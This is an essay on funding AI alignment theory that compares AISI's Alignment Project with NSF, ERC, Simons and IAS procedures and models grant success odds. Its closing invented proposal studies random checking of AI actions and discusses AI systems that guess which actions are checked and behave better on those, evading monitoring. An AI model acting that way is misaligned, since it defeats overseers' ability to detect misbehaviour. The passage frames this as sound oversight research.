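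The fund's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants, and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million to the fund. Nothing indicates that the advisory board chose the grants, so these connections are not evidence of favouritism. But an alignment funder would struggle to assemble a board of that quality without such connections, while a number theory panel can usually find respected members at universities that have not applied in the round.

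NSF's rule on conflicts of interest could leave an alignment panel with no eligible reviewers. Open Philanthropy's approach in 2016, which was to ask outsiders only about the mathematics, works better. A funder could go further and also ask outsiders factual questions that bear on relevance. For example, a machine learning researcher with no opinion about alignment can say whether current AI systems satisfy a theorem's assumptions. Whether future systems will satisfy them is still a matter of judgement, and the funder needs to hear from people who disagree about it.

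### Salaries and deadlines

NSF could give Williams less than half of what he asked for because his university paid most of his salary. Some alignment theorists are in the same position, including Alignment Project grantees Dirk Bergemann, an economist at Yale, and Stephen Morris, an economist at MIT. Others depend on grants for their living, and a funder who halves one may lose the researcher.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) says the fund pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee submits "milestone-based reporting", and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Bergemann's university can easily cover the delay. A theorist with no employer would need savings to cover it, and would have to invent milestones for a proof. An alignment funder that wants theorists without employers has to pay their whole salaries, probably for fewer of them, and give them reasonable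 notice before ending their funding. Or it could pay a university or an institute to employ them, much as NSF pays for members at the Institute for Advanced Study.

Mathematicians could wait more than 350 years for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because the delay endangered nobody, but alignment researchers don't know how long they have. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that people might well solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers considered the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years, and ten of those years have passed. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers as saying that AI's mathematical ability rose within this year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher.

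A funder who expects powerful AI soon should prefer theory that can be useful before it is complete. That is a reason to ask for intermediate results, as the NSF panel did with Williams, but not to give up on theory, since forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ widely and AI may also speed up the proofs.

Short-lived programmes also make it harder for rejected applicants to try again. Williams could keep applying to NSF until he succeeded. The British government announced the Alignment Project's grants in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and said a second round was coming. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out therefore can't simply revise and resubmit their proposals.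 Alignment funders could copy NSF's regular calls at little cost, even if each call offered less money.

### When a theorem is enough

A mathematics funder who backs a proof of a famous conjecture has succeeded once the proof is correct, but an alignment funder must also wait to see whether anyone can use the theorem. Altair's anonymous critic raises this concern by asking why people in AI safety should give "any money or status" to a branch of mathematics that isn't concerned with reducing the danger.

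The critic is right about a funder whose only aim is safety. But a mathematics funder might reasonably pay for the same theorem, so alignment theorists whose work is good mathematics should apply to one. They would still compete with number theorists working on better-known problems.

Even mathematicians want more from a result than a correct proof. An independent group that advises on AI in mathematics, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, called OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts the beginning of human understanding of the results, not the completion (ČT24, *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found only seven relevant (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

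An alignment funder can count some smaller theoretical results as successes, such as a counterexample that stops others from relying on a flawed safety method, or a definition that experimenters start to use. Reviewers can recognise both within a few years. Neither is worth as much as a working solution, and a funder that counted every adopted definition as a major success would soon overestimate its progress.

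### How many grants are enough

NSF expects to make several hundred awards under its current mathematics call, so it can be nearly certain that some will go very well. Alignment funders make far fewer. If each grant independently has a 5% chance of leading to a major result, the chance that at least one of *n* grants does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 40% for 10 grants and about 95% for 60, the number AISI funded.

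AISI's 60 grants average about £450,000 each, so ten would cost £4.5 million and all 60 cost £27 million. The larger sum looks well spent if each grant has a 5% chance of producing a major result, but nobody has measured that chance. If it is 1%, the chance that 60 grants produce at least one major result drops to 45%. The funder also has to recognise the result. If it recognises only half of the major results it funds, its chance of getting at least one it recognises from 60 grants is 78%, even at 5% per grant.

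The assumption that grants are independent is the least realistic. Suppose all 60 theorists assume that powerful AI will work in a certain way, and there is a 50% chance that it will. Each grant has a 10% chance of success if they are right, and all the grants fail if they are wrong. Each grant still has a 5% chance overall, so the funder still gets three major results on average. But those results now tend to come together or not at all, so the chance of getting at least one can't exceed 50%, however many such grants the funder makes.

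Dividing the grants among different assumptions, each with its own 50% chance of being right, recovers most of the loss:

| How the 60 grants are divided | Chance of at least one major result |
|---|---|
| All independent | 95% |
| Six assumptions, ten grants each | 91% |
| Three assumptions, 20 grants each | 82% |
| One assumption for all 60 | 50% |

AISI funds mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, which should help diversify the research. But an economist and a learning theorist may both assume that companies will train future AI roughly as they do now. A funder should therefore sort its grants by their assumptions about AI as well as by field. A single panel will also tend to pick proposals that share its assumptions, so letting one dissenting reviewer fund a proposal would be more useful in alignment than in pure mathematics.

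### An invented proposal

The applicant in this example and all her marks are invented. She finished a doctorate in probability three years ago and has a university job that ends next summer. She has two papers. The first, in a good journal, solved a known problem about random sampling. The second is a preprint about checking AI systems, with a Lean proof. She wants $260,000 for two years, mostly for her own salary.

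She is studying how many of an AI system's actions people need to check. If the system misbehaves in 1% of its actions and people check 300 at random, the probability that they catch at least one bad action is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Her preprint proves a more general guarantee of this kind, but only for systems that can't tell which actions people will check. A system that can partly guess might behave better on those actions. If this halves the rate of bad actions among the ones checked, the probability falls to 78%.

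She plans to prove how quickly the guarantee weakens as the system's guesses get better. She will start with systems that have no memory, then move to systems that remember earlier checks. Last, she will study several copies that share information, which may have no simple answer.

| Procedure | Marks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| NSF mathematics panel | Very Good, Very Good, Good | Decline, close to the cut-off |
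| ERC Starting Grant | 4.5, 3.5 and 3 out of 5, then a B | Reject at step 1 |
| Simons Investigators, 2023 rules | None | Ineligible |
| Institute for Advanced Study, postdoctoral membership | 4 out of 5 (the Institute publishes no scale) | Accept for one year |

The NSF reviewers like her intermediate problems, but one thinks the first is too easy and the last too vague. At least three-quarters of applicants are rejected, so those reviews aren't good enough unless the program officer wants to build up the subject. Even a grant wouldn't solve her main problem, because NSF typically pays two months of summer salary and she is about to lose her salary for the other ten months.

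At the ERC, the enthusiastic reviewer's mark of 4.5 forces the panel to discuss the proposal. That reviewer says the question is important and the approach convincing. The others see that the applicant has published one paper, doubt that she is ready to lead a project, and think her two-year plan looks slight beside five-year ones. She gets a B, which also keeps her out of the next year's call. She might have reached step 2 if the enthusiastic reviewer had been the only specialist on the panel and had argued well.

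The Simons Foundation would never have heard of her, because she has no tenure. Even without the tenure rule, her university would probably have given its two places in mathematics to people with longer records.

She does best at the Institute because its professors see different evidence. They read her first paper themselves, and a probabilist they trust writes that he tried the same problem and failed. She gets a year's stipend and no milestones. If she had been just as good but had known nobody whose letter the professors would trust, they would probably have turned her down.

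None of the four asks whether real AI systems can tell when people are checking them, though her theorem is useful only if they sometimes guess wrong. An alignment funder that split the questions as Open Philanthropy did might get marks of 4 and 3.5 from outsiders for the mathematics, and 5 and 2 from its advisers for relevance. Averaging the marks would hide the advisers' disagreement. If the advisers explained their marks, the funder would learn that the one who gave a 2 thinks AI systems can already spot nearly every check, while the one who gave a 5 thinks they do little better than chance.

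Somebody could measure that on existing systems in a few months. The funder could pay for the measurement and her first nine months of salary, then decide about the rest early enough for her to find another job if it declines. Future systems may guess much better than current ones, so a reassuring result may not hold for long. Her theorem, if she can prove it, would apply to any level of guessing, so people could measure how well each new system guesses and use the theorem to work out how many actions to check.
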